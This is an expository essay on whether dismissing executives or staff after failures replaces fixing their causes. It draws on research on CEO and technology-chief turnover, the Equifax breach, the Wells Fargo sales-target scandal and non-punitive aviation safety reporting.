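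Companies seem to choose successors with investors, analysts and the media in mind. Gomulya and Boeker (2014), in *How firms respond to financial restatement*, found that successors with strong credentials drew better reactions from all three groups. The groups reacted before the new chief executive had done any work in the job, although strong credentials may predict good performance.

### Why a higher share price is not evidence of learning

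A share price reflects what investors expect to earn from the company. Suppose a chemical company has a leaking storage tank that would cost $50 million to replace, and it expects to pay only $30 million in fines and claims if it leaves the tank alone. Replacing the tank would make the neighbors safer but could lower the share price. Dismissing the plant's boss could raise the price by persuading investors that regulators will go easier on the company, even if the tank keeps leaking.

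Even where safety and profit coincide, investors trade on the announcement of a dismissal before anyone can know whether the company will fix what went wrong. Huson and colleagues point out that a dismissal may suggest better management to come, but may also reveal that the old management was worse than anyone had realized, so the share price could fall even if the successor is an improvement. Earlier studies of changes in top management variously found price rises, price falls and almost no movement.

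The share price reaction to a new chief executive has some value as a forecast. In a sample of large American companies, Huson and colleagues found an average abnormal return of 0.344% when a company announced a new chief executive. Companies whose shares rose more also tended to have better operating results afterwards. This suggests that investors can anticipate profits, but profits may depend very little on whether the company has fixed the cause of an accident or a fraud.

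### Damage to reputation

*Unmet expectations*, a recent article in the Strategic Management Journal, finds that dismissing a chief executive significantly damages a company's reputation, even after allowing for its financial results. It suggests that this happens because people expect an orderly succession and a dismissal draws attention to problems inside the company. The damage is greater when the chief executive had won awards, received a lot of press coverage or led a company that was performing well.

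Dismissing a chief executive can also hurt the directors involved. Felix von Meyerinck, Jonas Romer and Markus Schmid of the University of St. Gallen studied 607 elections, held between 2003 and 2017, in which directors sought another term. To separate a director's reputation from the troubles of the company that made the dismissal, they looked at how shareholders voted on the same director at other companies. Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025) reports that votes withheld from directors involved in a dismissal rose by nearly 20% on average and that the effect lasted for three years. An earlier Board Agenda article on the research reports that involvement in a dismissal raised the probability of losing a board seat by 55% over the next twelve months.

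Shareholders punished directors only for dismissals that pointed to a failure by the board, such as monitoring the chief executive poorly or acting too late. Football directors are in almost the opposite position, since they face more blame for keeping a manager than for sacking him. Company directors who expect to lose votes may be slower to dismiss a chief executive. They may also have more reason to present the chief executive as the whole problem, since a fuller account of the failure would include their own part in it.

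### Later performance

Regression to the mean affects companies as well as football teams, and Huson and colleagues built their study around it. They treat a company's performance in any year as the sum of two things:

performance = quality of management + luck

Two theories offer different accounts of what dismissing a chief executive does. According to the "improved management" theory, managers differ in quality and boards replace poor ones with better ones. According to the "scapegoat" theory, all managers are equally good and those who lose their jobs are unlucky, but boards have to dismiss them because otherwise the others would stop making an effort. This is a narrower meaning of scapegoating than usual, and it gives the practice a purpose. Both theories predict some recovery as luck returns to normal, but only the improved management theory predicts that companies that change their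 chief executive will recover more than equally troubled companies that don't.

Huson and colleagues studied 1,344 chief executive successions at large American companies between 1971 and 1994, of which 16% were forced. They measured performance as operating income divided by assets. They matched each company with others, nearly always in a similar industry, whose performance in the year before the change was within 10% of its own, and followed both until three years after the change.

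After a forced departure, performance rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points. It rose by 1.3 points relative to the comparison companies, which implies that those companies did not recover. Huson and colleagues took the 1.3 points as their estimate of the gain in management quality and rejected the scapegoat theory.

Huson and colleagues also matched companies on their average performance over three years and got similar results. Matching on a single bad year would group a usually strong company in a temporary slump with companies that are always weak, and the stronger company would recover more than the others under any chief executive.

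Other results in the study weaken the case for dismissal. The median company that forced out its chief executive showed no clear gain over its comparison group, so a minority of large recoveries probably accounts for much of the average improvement. Companies whose chief executives left voluntarily, mostly by retiring, gained 0.9 points over their comparison group, and the difference between forced and voluntary departures was not reliable. If much of the benefit comes from having someone new, a board could get it from a planned succession without blaming anyone. In the published version of the study, Huson and colleagues (2004) report larger improvements when the successor came from outside and when outsiders dominated the board.

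Accounting can also make a new chief executive's results look better. Many new chief executives write off assets that are worth less than their recorded value, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Challenges of Succeeding a Long-Tenured CEO* (2023) finds the largest write-offs after long-serving predecessors. A write-off reduces the company's recorded assets, so the same operating income becomes a higher percentage of them. This could explain some of the improvement after a succession. The write-off can still be honest, since it records losses that the predecessor had not.

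Hilger, Mankel and Richter (2013) pooled the results of many studies in *The Use and Effectiveness of Top Executive Dismissal*. On average, share prices rose when a dismissal was announced, but dismissal had no significant effect on long-term performance. Some companies may still gain a great deal from a dismissal, as some football clubs do.

### Repeat misconduct

Profit is at best an indirect measure of whether a company has learned from wrongdoing, because a company can become more profitable by continuing to cheat. *Meet the new boss*, a thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, examines whether companies that dismiss their chief executive after misconduct are less likely to offend again. It covers S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2024 and uses offense records from Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties. It uses a proportional hazards model to estimate whether a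 dismissal changes the rate at which the next offense occurs.

Dismissing the chief executive did not significantly reduce repeat offending. Appointing an outsider, or someone with links to charities, did not help either, although earlier research had suggested that a successor's characteristics could reduce misconduct. The thesis concludes that dismissal signals change without producing the reforms that would prevent further misconduct.

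The result fits part (b) of the substitution claim but supports it only weakly. If dismissals took the place of repairs, one might expect them to make repeat offending more likely, and the thesis did not find that. An effect that is not statistically significant may also be real but too small or too variable to detect. Companies probably dismiss their chief executives after the worst offenses, so those that do may have had deeper problems to begin with. Penalties also arrive late, so a fine in a new chief executive's second year may be for something that happened under the old one. A successor who cooperates with regulators might also bring more old offenses to light.

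By contrast, an older published study, *The changing of the guard* (Simpson and Koper, 1997), counted the reported antitrust offenses of 43 manufacturing companies over 22 years, such as agreements with competitors to fix prices. Companies that had offended before were more likely to offend again, but a change in top management generally reduced offending. It made no difference whether the new leaders came from inside or outside the company.

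Simpson and Koper looked at changes in top management for any reason and at one family of offenses, whereas the thesis looked at dismissals after many kinds of misconduct. Price fixing often depends on senior people who know and trust their counterparts at rival companies, so a new executive may break up the arrangement just by not being part of it. But a factory that releases toxic waste because its equipment is old will keep doing so unless the new executive replaces the equipment.

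### When a new chief executive changes the company

A new chief executive seems most likely to make a difference where the failure came from decisions that chief executives make themselves, such as buying other companies. Alexandridis, Doukas and Mavis (2019), in *Does firing a CEO pay off?*, found that acquisitions by successors of dismissed chief executives brought shareholders significantly higher gains than those of their predecessors, and higher gains than those of the average chief executive. Huson and colleagues cite research by Michael Weisbach in which companies sold poorly performing businesses after a change at the top. The chief executive who bought a business may be more reluctant than her successor to admit that it was a mistake.

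In both examples the new chief executive could correct the problem by making different decisions. But weak controls, understaffed departments and badly designed bonuses remain after the person who created them leaves, and a successor has to find them before she can change them. She also reports to the same board, which may have approved them.

Hardly any of this research observes the repair itself. *Financial executive qualifications, financial executive turnover, and adverse SOX 404 opinions* (Li, Sun and Ettredge, 2010) comes closest. Since 2004, auditors of many American public companies have had to report whether the company's internal controls, the checks meant to catch errors in its accounts, have serious weaknesses. Companies that failed this test in its first year had less qualified finance chiefs than other companies. They were also more likely to change their finance chief in the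 following year and to hire one with better qualifications. Where the old finance chief didn't know enough about accounting to run the checks, hiring someone who does is part of the repair.

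## Technology chiefs replaced after data breaches

Repeat data breaches are unusually well documented because every American state requires companies to disclose when outsiders obtain personal information such as medical records or credit card numbers. Researchers can therefore see which companies replaced their technology chief after a breach and which had another breach.

Say and Vasudeva (2020), in *Learning from Digital Failures*, followed 8,760 listed American companies from 2005 to 2016 and looked at two ways of responding to data breaches. A company could replace its chief technology officer, or whoever did that job under another title, or it could sell a subsidiary in an unrelated industry. A company that owns both a bank and a hotel chain, for example, probably runs different computer systems with different security habits, and an attacker who gets into the hotels' network may be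 able to reach the bank's. Selling the hotels leaves attackers fewer ways in and makes it easier for managers to hold everyone to the same procedures.

Say and Vasudeva counted only breaches that involved hacking or an insider, and found 275 of them at 180 of the companies. The analysis of technology chiefs needed data about boards of directors, so it covers a smaller group of 1,807 companies from the S&P 1500, of which 108 had a breach.

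### What a hazard ratio means

A simple count of later breaches would be misleading because a company that replaced its technology chief in 2006 had ten years in which to suffer another breach, while one that did so in 2015 had only one year. A hazard model accounts for this by estimating, at each point in time, the rate of new breaches among the companies that could still have one. Researchers count a company with no further breach by the end of 2016 as safe until then and assume nothing about 2017.

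The hazard ratio compares two such rates:

rate of new breaches after a response = hazard ratio × rate without it

A ratio of 1 means the response makes no difference, 2 means breaches occur at twice the rate, and 0.5 means they occur at half the rate. Say and Vasudeva also compared each company with itself at other times. This removes the effect of permanent differences between companies, such as a bank attracting more hackers than a quarry.

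### What companies did, and whether it happened again

After a data breach, companies replaced their technology chief at an estimated rate of about ten times the usual and sold unrelated subsidiaries at about five times the usual. They did not sell more subsidiaries in their own industry than usual, which fits the idea that they were trying to simplify the company.

The tenfold figure is very imprecise, as its standard error implies that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to nearly 40. In the raw data, breaches and replacements in the same year were almost uncorrelated (0.003), so the large effect appears only after the model's adjustments. Say and Vasudeva also inferred replacements from whether the same person still held the job a year later, so their count may include some retirements and moves to better jobs.

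The table gives their estimates of what happened next, with 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors.

| Response to a breach | Hazard ratio for another breach | 95% range | Breaches behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an unrelated subsidiary | 0.42 | 0.17 to 1.07 | 89 |
| Replacing the technology chief | 1.32 | 0.24 to 7.3 | 66 |

Companies that sold an unrelated subsidiary had further breaches at a rate 58% lower than they otherwise would have, though this result does not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Companies that replaced their technology chief had further breaches at a slightly higher rate, but the difference was far from significant.

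### Why Say and Vasudeva call the replacements symbolic

Say and Vasudeva conclude that selling subsidiaries after a breach is a corrective step, whereas replacing the technology chief is mostly symbolic and perhaps scapegoating. A replacement shows investors, customers and regulators that the company has acted, but does little to prevent the next breach.

Say and Vasudeva also found that after a breach, companies were more likely to sell unrelated subsidiaries if their earnings had fallen below their own average for the previous three years. They were more likely to replace the technology chief if their earnings were above that average, or above their industry's. Say and Vasudeva suggest that a struggling company takes the failure more seriously, while a prosperous one may see it as a normal part of doing business and settle for a change that is visible but not too disruptive. They acknowledge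 a more innocent explanation, that successful companies find it easier to attract a replacement.

An executive at a large discount retailer said that after a breach the company hired a new technology chief, who made many company-wide changes and left after nine months. Two successors did not stay long either. "Not sure if anything really changed around here," the executive said. The replacements sound more disruptive than symbolic, because the first new chief did try to change things.

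Another of their results counts against the view that the replacements were mainly for show. Companies were no more likely to replace the technology chief when their share price had fallen or regulators were watching them closely. If the replacements were mainly symbolic, they should have been more common under that pressure, especially since investors sometimes reward a dismissal that comes with no reform.

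### How much the recurrence figures can bear

The study found no significant effect from replacing the technology chief, but it can't rule one out. Very few of the 8,760 companies had a second breach, so the range in the table is wide: a replacement could cut the rate of further breaches by three quarters or multiply it by seven. That range also overlaps with most of the range for selling a subsidiary, so the study does not establish that selling works better than replacing.

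Companies also choose how to respond to a breach. Those that replace their technology chief may have had the worst problems to begin with, as may those that dismiss a chief executive after misconduct. That would make replacing the technology chief look less useful than it is.

Say and Vasudeva tried to correct for this by finding something that affects whether a company replaces its technology chief but has no other connection with breaches. They used the share of directors from outside the company. For sales of subsidiaries, they used the number of years since the company first listed its shares. Neither choice is entirely convincing, because outside directors may ask harder questions about security and older companies may run older computer systems.

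Undetected breaches are missing from the data, and some breaches come to light only much later. LinkedIn users' information appeared online four years after the company was breached. A new technology chief who installs better monitoring may discover intrusions that the old one would have missed, which makes the company's record look worse even though its security has improved. A new chief who knows how their predecessor lost the job may instead be less eager to look, and so find fewer.

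The figures for selling subsidiaries may be misleading because if hackers later break into a sold subsidiary, the breach counts against the new owner. Say and Vasudeva could not tell whether companies had sold the unit that was hacked or a different one. If they sold the hacked unit, the seller's record would improve even though the unit's customers were no safer. The companies generally said they were selling to unlock the value of the business and did not mention the breach, but mentioning it would have lowered the price.

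### Which breaches cost information chiefs their jobs

Many companies put a chief information officer (CIO) in charge of their computer systems. In *The Impact of Information Security Breach Incidents on CIO Turnover*, Banker and Feng (2019) studied 348 companies between 2008 and 2016 to see whether the cause of a breach affects the CIO's chances of keeping the job. To focus on forced departures, they left out CIOs who retired, died, were promoted or left because of a merger.

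Breaches caused by a deficiency in the company's systems made the CIO 72% more likely to leave. These breaches include those caused by badly designed software, such as a bank website that showed customers the accounts of other people with the same surname, and attacks on systems that the company had not kept up to date. Banker and Feng found no such increase after fraud or human error. In one case of fraud, an insurance employee with legitimate access sold customers' records, and in one case of human error, an employee lost a laptop containing colleagues' social security numbers. Chief executives were more likely to leave after both system deficiencies and human error, while finance chiefs were no more likely to leave after any kind of breach.

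Banker and Feng take this as evidence that executives are held responsible for failures in the duties they directly control. It doesn't look like indiscriminate scapegoating, because a board that only wanted someone to blame could have dismissed the CIO after any breach. But the cause of a breach is not always easy to classify. A CIO may have left a system out of date because the chief executive refused to pay for a new one. A lost laptop does much less harm if the company has encrypted it, and encryption is normally the CIO's responsibility. Sorting breaches by the final event can therefore wrongly blame or wrongly excuse the CIO.

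Banker and Feng's study does not track whether the companies had more breaches. In LSE Business Review, they warn that a dismissal may be only symbolic if the company does nothing to prevent similar breaches, and that frequent changes in leadership also carry risks.

### Equifax: one employee or the whole system

In 2017 hackers spent 76 days inside the systems of Equifax, an American company that collects financial records and sells credit reports. They compromised the personal information of 148 million people, more than half of all American adults. The hackers got in through a known software flaw for which a fix was already available.

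Richard Smith, who had just resigned as chief executive of Equifax, testified before a House committee that October. He said the person responsible for telling others to apply the patch had not done so, which International Business Times reported as blaming the breach on a single individual. The day before the hearing, Equifax had dismissed Graeme Payne, a senior technology manager, for failing to forward an email about the flaw.

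Smith gave a somewhat broader account in his written evidence to a Senate committee the next day, *Prepared Testimony of Richard F. Smith* (2017). He blamed "both human error and technology failures" and accepted that Equifax had not met its responsibility to protect people's data.

The House Oversight Committee spent 14 months on its own investigation and reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents. It concluded that Equifax could have prevented the breach by dealing with security problems that were already observable, according to Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018). Its findings, summarized in *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), include several latent conditions:

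- Nobody had clear authority over information technology, which left a gap between the people who wrote security policies and those who had to carry them out.
- Equifax had grown aggressively and gathered more and more data on old, complicated, custom-built systems that were hard to secure.
- It had let more than 300 security certificates expire, including 79 that it needed for monitoring important parts of its business. One had been out of date for 19 months, so Equifax could not see the stolen data leaving its network.

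Smith's account and the Committee's can both be true. A missed instruction may explain how the hackers got in, but not why they went unnoticed for 76 days. If Equifax had examined only the employee's mistake, it could have hired someone more reliable or improved how it passed on instructions, and still been unable to see data leaving. Replacing an employee also doesn't fix a company's dependence on one person to pass on urgent warnings.

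The Committee's Republican staff wrote the report, and National Mortgage News' *House panel slams Equifax for breach but offers no legislative fix* reports that the Committee's Democrats complained that it ignored their recommendations. Equifax said that it had too little time to respond to highly technical findings. Investigators who know that a breach has happened will find faults that look obvious in hindsight, and other companies with old systems and expired certificates may have been luckier. Still, the expired certificate was a specific fault directly connected to the harm, and Equifax could have fixed it at any point in those 19 months.

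Equifax's chief executive and chief information officer also left, and both had much more control than Payne over how the company organized and paid for its security. Smith's Senate testimony outlined steps that Equifax had taken to put things right. Since the company did more than punish someone, the case mainly illustrates that the first public explanation of a failure can be much narrower than the causes an inquiry later finds.

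### New people and new systems

The most direct evidence suggests that replacing a technology chief helps rather than hinders repairs. *The strategic role of CIOs in IT controls* (2021) examined 890 companies and the weaknesses they disclosed in their information technology controls, such as poor checks on who can alter financial records. Companies that replaced their CIO were more likely to fix the weaknesses afterwards. Disclosing a weakness did not seem to make a replacement more likely, and the study criticizes companies for keeping their CIOs after such disclosures.

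This finding goes against part (b) of the substitution claim, that removing a person lowers the chance that an organization fixes the causes. It also resembles the earlier finding about finance chiefs and accounting controls. The study is based partly on the sunk cost effect, the tendency to stick with something because of what one has already put into it, which a newcomer would not feel. However, a board determined to fix a weakness may both replace the CIO and pay for the repair, in which case the replacement need not have caused the repair. Fixing a control weakness also achieves less than preventing a breach.

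Who runs a company seems to matter for security, but the technology chief is only one of the people involved. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* finds fewer breaches from 2005 to 2017 at companies whose chief executive has IT expertise. It also argues that no executive can reduce the risk alone.

Say and Vasudeva describe two retailers whose experiences show that a new technology chief also needs support from senior managers. Target replaced its CIO, chief executive and chairman within six months of a massive breach. It also opened a dedicated cybersecurity center and later became a leader in the field. At Home Depot, which had a breach in 2014, former employees said that managers had been slow to respond to threats since 2008. When staff asked for new software and training, the managers' usual answer was "We sell hammers." A new technology chief who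 reported to the same managers would probably have received the same answer.

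## Wells Fargo: thousands of dismissals while the sales targets stayed

Researchers who compare hundreds of companies can seldom find out why managers punished people and left the cause of a failure alone, but investigators of the American bank Wells Fargo could read its managers' emails. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees between January 2011 and March 2016 for improper sales practices, such as opening accounts customers had not asked for, according to a consent order from the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2016). Until October 2016, it kept the sales targets those employees had been trying to meet.

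Most of the detail comes from Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four of the bank's independent directors oversaw. Their law firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. But the directors were partly investigating themselves, since one of them chaired the board's risk committee. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called the report only nominally independent. The Federal Reserve later told Stephen Sanger, who had led the investigation, that his work as lead independent director had fallen short (*Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). The report is therefore more reliable on what managers wrote to each other than on what the board should have noticed.

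### Targets that half the regions would miss

Wells Fargo's branches belonged to a division called the Community Bank, whose leaders compared it to a chain of shops. They set targets for how many products, such as checking accounts and credit cards, each region had to sell, and kept raising them until 2013. Managers called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Bankers who fell short could lose bonuses, get poor reviews and sometimes lose their jobs.

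The bonuses were small. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 for the quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Employees caught cheating rarely mentioned the bonuses and usually blamed pressure to sell. Some opened an account without the customer's permission and moved the customer's money into it so that it would count as a genuine sale, which was known as simulated funding. Others signed up their relatives, and one branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts.

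Unwanted accounts also made the next year's target harder to reach because they counted toward the total that the region had to exceed. Bankers then needed even more of them to show growth.

### Fourteen years of dismissals

In 2002 Wells Fargo found that almost an entire branch in Colorado had cheated in a sales campaign. A task force decided to train staff better and then hold them strictly accountable. Two years later, a manager in the bank's investigations group reported that cases of sales cheating had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and dismissals from 21 to a projected 223. The manager concluded that employees felt they could not meet the targets without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them.

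Two other banks had revised their sales incentives and then dismissed far fewer people. The manager suggested that Wells Fargo consider reducing or abolishing its sales targets, which it did 12 years later. The chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and several others received the report, but the directors found no evidence that it went any higher. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, received a later memo that left out the report's content.

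The table covers events from 2011 onward. Its counts include people who resigned after an investigation, and the bank's documents give two different figures for 2014.

| Year | Staff who left over sales misconduct | Sales targets | What the board heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 935 | Raised | Not listed as a notable risk |
| 2012 | 1,142 | Raised | Not listed as a notable risk |
| 2013 | 1,229 | Cut slightly, still out of reach | Not listed as a notable risk |
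| 2014 | 1,293 or 1,327 | Cut again, still out of reach | A high risk, but improving |
| 2015 | 960 | Cut substantially for new staff only | About 230 dismissals |

The Los Angeles Times reported the cheating in late 2013. By then the head of human resources feared that the division was firing people without looking for a root cause. The division suspended its active monitoring for a few months so that a team could look for the cause. But Matthew Raphaelson, the executive responsible for the targets, led the team, and it made only small changes.

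### How the total came to look reassuring

When investigators suspected a banker of opening a false account, they had to establish whether she had broken the rules. If she had, the bank usually dismissed her without asking what had led her to do it, and her replacement faced the same target. At least 30% of the division's staff left every year, so one more departure attracted little attention.

Each department then dealt with its own part of the problem. Human resources had records of the cases but no way to combine them. The lawyers concentrated on lawsuits from dismissed employees, which cost little. Many people in both departments saw the cheating as "gaming" a bonus scheme, a matter between the bank and its staff, so nobody regularly checked whether it had harmed customers.

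In 2013 the bank's auditors rated the division's system for detecting sales misconduct "effective", partly because it identified offenders and the bank dismissed them. By that reasoning, a rise in dismissals would show that detection was working and a fall would suggest that misconduct was becoming rarer, so neither would have given the auditors a reason to question the sales targets.

Senior managers eventually saw a figure of about 1,000 departures a year, or 1% of the division's staff. The chief executive, John Stumpf, took this to mean that the other 99% were doing their jobs properly. Raphaelson found it "mind boggling" that the figure was so low. But it covered only the people the bank had caught, and they were different people each year, so in just over five years the bank dismissed roughly one person for every 20 jobs in the division.

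The managers could have used the total to test their explanation. If a few dishonest people were the problem, dismissing them should have made misconduct rarer, whatever the targets were. Instead, departures per employee quadrupled between 2007 and late 2013 as the targets became harder to meet, and the number of departures fell after the bank began to ease them. Better detection might explain the rise, and the suspension of monitoring might explain some of the fall. But the share of new accounts that received more than a trivial sum also worsened and then recovered, dropping from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012 before climbing above 95% by 2016.

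The board got even less information. In May 2015 the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, and the board's risk committee asked how many people the bank had dismissed. A draft of the reply gave the 1% figure for 2013 and 2014, but it was removed during a phone call between the division and the bank's lawyers. The Wells Fargo directors thought the most likely explanation was that Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's risk officer, had called the figure unreliable and Tolstedt had backed her. The head of internal investigations had defended the data. The committee was told instead that one investigation had led to 230 dismissals, and that the cause was deliberate misconduct by employees rather than the targets.

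Committee members concluded that the problem was largely confined to southern California. The board's audit committee received accurate figures for 2014 and 2015 a year later, and the directors learned the five-year total from the CFPB settlement in September 2016. However, the audit committee's papers had mentioned sales cheating since at least 2002, alongside embezzlement and other staff offenses.

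### Which managers the directors held responsible

The directors concluded that the root cause was a distorted sales culture and performance management system, combined with aggressive sales management. They found that Tolstedt had resisted changing the sales model and had kept negative information from the rest of the bank. When a regional head discussed sales pressure with the bank's chief risk officer, Tolstedt told the regional head to stop talking to him. The directors also found that Stumpf had been too slow to question a model he had long championed.

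The board dismissed Tolstedt, Raphaelson, Russ Anderson and two regional leaders for cause, and took back or withheld more than $180 million in pay from senior leaders. It was more lenient with managers who had challenged the targets. Between 2011 and 2015, the most senior person to leave over sales misconduct was an area president, two levels above a branch manager. Stumpf told senators that the employees who lost their jobs in those years earned $35,000 to $60,000 a year on average, according to EY's (2016) summary of the hearing.

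### Why the bank could not simply keep the bankers

Many of the dismissed employees had knowingly broken clear rules. A majority admitted misconduct, which in some cases included forging customers' signatures. Even a just culture, which is lenient toward honest mistakes, would punish that. Keeping these bankers would have left customers' accounts in the hands of people who had misused them, and honest employees would have kept ranking below cheats in sales. Employees also taught each other how to cheat and took these methods to new branches, so dismissing someone could stop a bad practice from spreading.

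The bank's insurance also limited its choice about dismissals. Federal law requires national banks to insure against employee dishonesty, and the insurance doesn't cover anyone already known to have committed certain dishonest acts. Wells Fargo therefore normally had to dismiss such employees. It obtained an exception from the insurer for a Colorado branch because the branch would otherwise have lost most of its staff.

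These reasons justify dismissing people who forge signatures, but not keeping the targets. Dismissal was also a weak deterrent, because bankers feared being fired for missing a target too. A banker who expected to miss hers had a reason to cheat if she thought she wouldn't get caught.

### Would the targets have stayed anyway?

Wells Fargo looks like a clear example of substitution in the strict sense, where punishing people makes it less likely that anyone fixes the cause. The auditors and Stumpf both took the dismissals as a sign that the bank had the problem under control. But the bank's leaders also believed in the sales targets, which is a simpler reason for keeping them. According to one witness, Tolstedt was "scared to death" that ending the division's January sales campaign would hurt sales for the whole year. She might have defended the targets just as firmly if the bank had dismissed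 nobody.

Only a comparison with similar banks that responded differently could separate these explanations. The closest examples are the two banks in the 2004 report, which had also been dismissing staff for cheating but revised their incentives. They show that dismissals do not always prevent a repair, but two banks are too few to show whether dismissals make one less likely. Wells Fargo is also well documented because it ended in a scandal. A bank that dismissed some cheats and quietly lowered its targets would probably not have prompted a 110-page investigation. The case is good evidence that dismissals can help managers overlook a cause for more than a decade, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

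### Pressure on the bank

On September 8, 2016, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties to the CFPB, Los Angeles, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The bank estimated that employees had opened more than two million accounts that customers may not have authorized (CFPB, 2016). Five days later, it announced that it would abolish its sales targets.

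Outside pressure seems to have ended the sales targets, which 14 years of dismissing branch staff had not done. However, Tolstedt had stopped running the division at the end of July, and her successor had no record of defending the targets. Removing her may have done more to fix the problem than dismissing thousands of junior staff. The bank had also reduced the targets somewhat after the newspaper articles, well before any regulator fined it.

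Abolishing the targets did not fix the bank's wider weaknesses. In 2017 Wells Fargo raised its estimate of possibly unauthorized accounts to 3.5 million after reviewing a longer period. It also found that it might have harmed up to 800,000 customers by charging them for car insurance they didn't need, according to a U.S. Senate (2017) hearing. Some had their vehicles wrongly repossessed. The insurance charges were another sign of poor control over risk, although sales targets had not caused them.

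In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk management. The bank also agreed to replace four directors. Unlike a fine, the asset cap would keep costing the bank money until its changes satisfied the regulator. Wells Fargo expected to lose $300 million to $400 million in pre-tax profit in the first year, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Hobbled By The Fed, $400M In Profits At Risk*.

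The cap lasted more than seven years. Stumpf's successor, Tim Sloan, left in 2019 amid criticism of the bank's compliance, and the cap stayed in place under the next chief executive. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap in June 2025, after outside reviews and its own assessment, and ended the rest of the order in March 2026.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr credited the repair to focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision, as quoted in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The growth cap gave managers a strong reason to finish the work, but nobody knows how much they would have done without it. The Federal Reserve was also judging its own remedy. It assessed the bank's governance, which is only indirect evidence of whether customers are safer.

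The OCC pursued 11 former executives individually. It collected more than $43 million and banned Stumpf and Tolstedt from banking for life, according to Banking Dive. Tolstedt was the only executive to face prison, but in 2023 a court sentenced her to six months of home confinement. In January 2025 the OCC ordered the former chief auditor to pay $7 million and Russ Anderson to pay $10 million, but the auditor settled for $100,000 in April (OCC, 2025) and Russ Anderson settled in October without a fine.

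Russ Anderson argued in court that the regulator had made her a scapegoat (Hill, 2025, *OCC 'Erred Across The Board,' Ex-Wells Fargo Exec Says*). She did not set the sales targets, so her argument has merit if she was blamed for causing the cheating. But she controlled what she told her superiors, and the OCC (2025) found that she had repeatedly played down the misconduct and failed to pass on known risks. Her case ended nine years after the bank abolished the targets, so its outcome could not have affected that decision. At most, it might make risk officers elsewhere quicker to pass on bad news, though the warning is weak because her penalty fell from $10 million to nothing.

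## Reporting accidents with and without fear of punishment: airlines and Chinese safety quotas

Wells Fargo's managers had years of records about cheating in their branches, but in aviation the person who made a mistake may be the only one who knows about it. A pilot who misreads her altitude and corrects the mistake in time can land and tell nobody. Whether she reports it matters for parts (c) and (d) of the substitution claim, that people who expect punishment report fewer errors and that organizations with fewer reports learn more slowly.

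On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the near miss, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

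The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting program in 1975. The FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, and AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the agency recognized this would make people reluctant to trust the program. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which doesn't enforce aviation rules, to receive the reports. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976 and still runs it.

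### How the American system protects a reporter

A pilot who climbs 500 feet above the altitude a controller gave her can report the error to NASA on a form that includes a strip with her name and contact details. NASA may use the strip to ask her for more information. It then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Its staff also delete anything else in the report that could identify her or the other people involved. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not ask NASA for such reports or use them to punish anyone.

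The FAA may still learn of the error from another source, such as the controller. In that case it can find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that she is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
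- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have.

The returned strip gives her that proof. But her report is not confidential if it describes a crime or an accident. NASA passes those reports, with names attached, to the FAA and either the Department of Justice or the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. NASA tells people not to send it reports of, for example, hijacking, bomb threats or drug running.

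These rules are close to a just culture, but some conduct falls between an honest error and a deliberate violation. *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, from the law firm Shackelford, describes a case in which the NTSB agreed with a judge that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the waiver did not protect him. A pilot who isn't sure how a judge would classify her mistake can still report it safely, because the FAA will not see her name, but she can't count on escaping a penalty if the FAA learns of the mistake some other way.

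NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846. More than half came from airline and air taxi pilots, and only 260 came from mechanics. That month, NASA sent 36 alerts to organizations that might be able to correct a hazard. Over the system's history, it has issued about one alert for every 280 reports. Other reports go into a public database or a newsletter, where pilots can read about other people's mistakes.

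### Denmark changes the law

Danish pilots used to file reports voluntarily, but their reports could lead to prosecution, and the authorities could release them to the press on request. In August 2001, Denmark made reporting compulsory, made it illegal to disclose the reports, and barred prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, anyone who breaches the confidentiality rule can be punished.

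Reports of operational problems, most of which had previously come from pilots, rose by more than 75% over the next two years, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The authorities received 3,617 reports in 2002. About 2,500 of them concerned operational problems, which implies that the old system had produced at most about 1,400 such reports a year. About 870 others concerned air traffic control and included a type of problem that nobody had previously reported to the authority.

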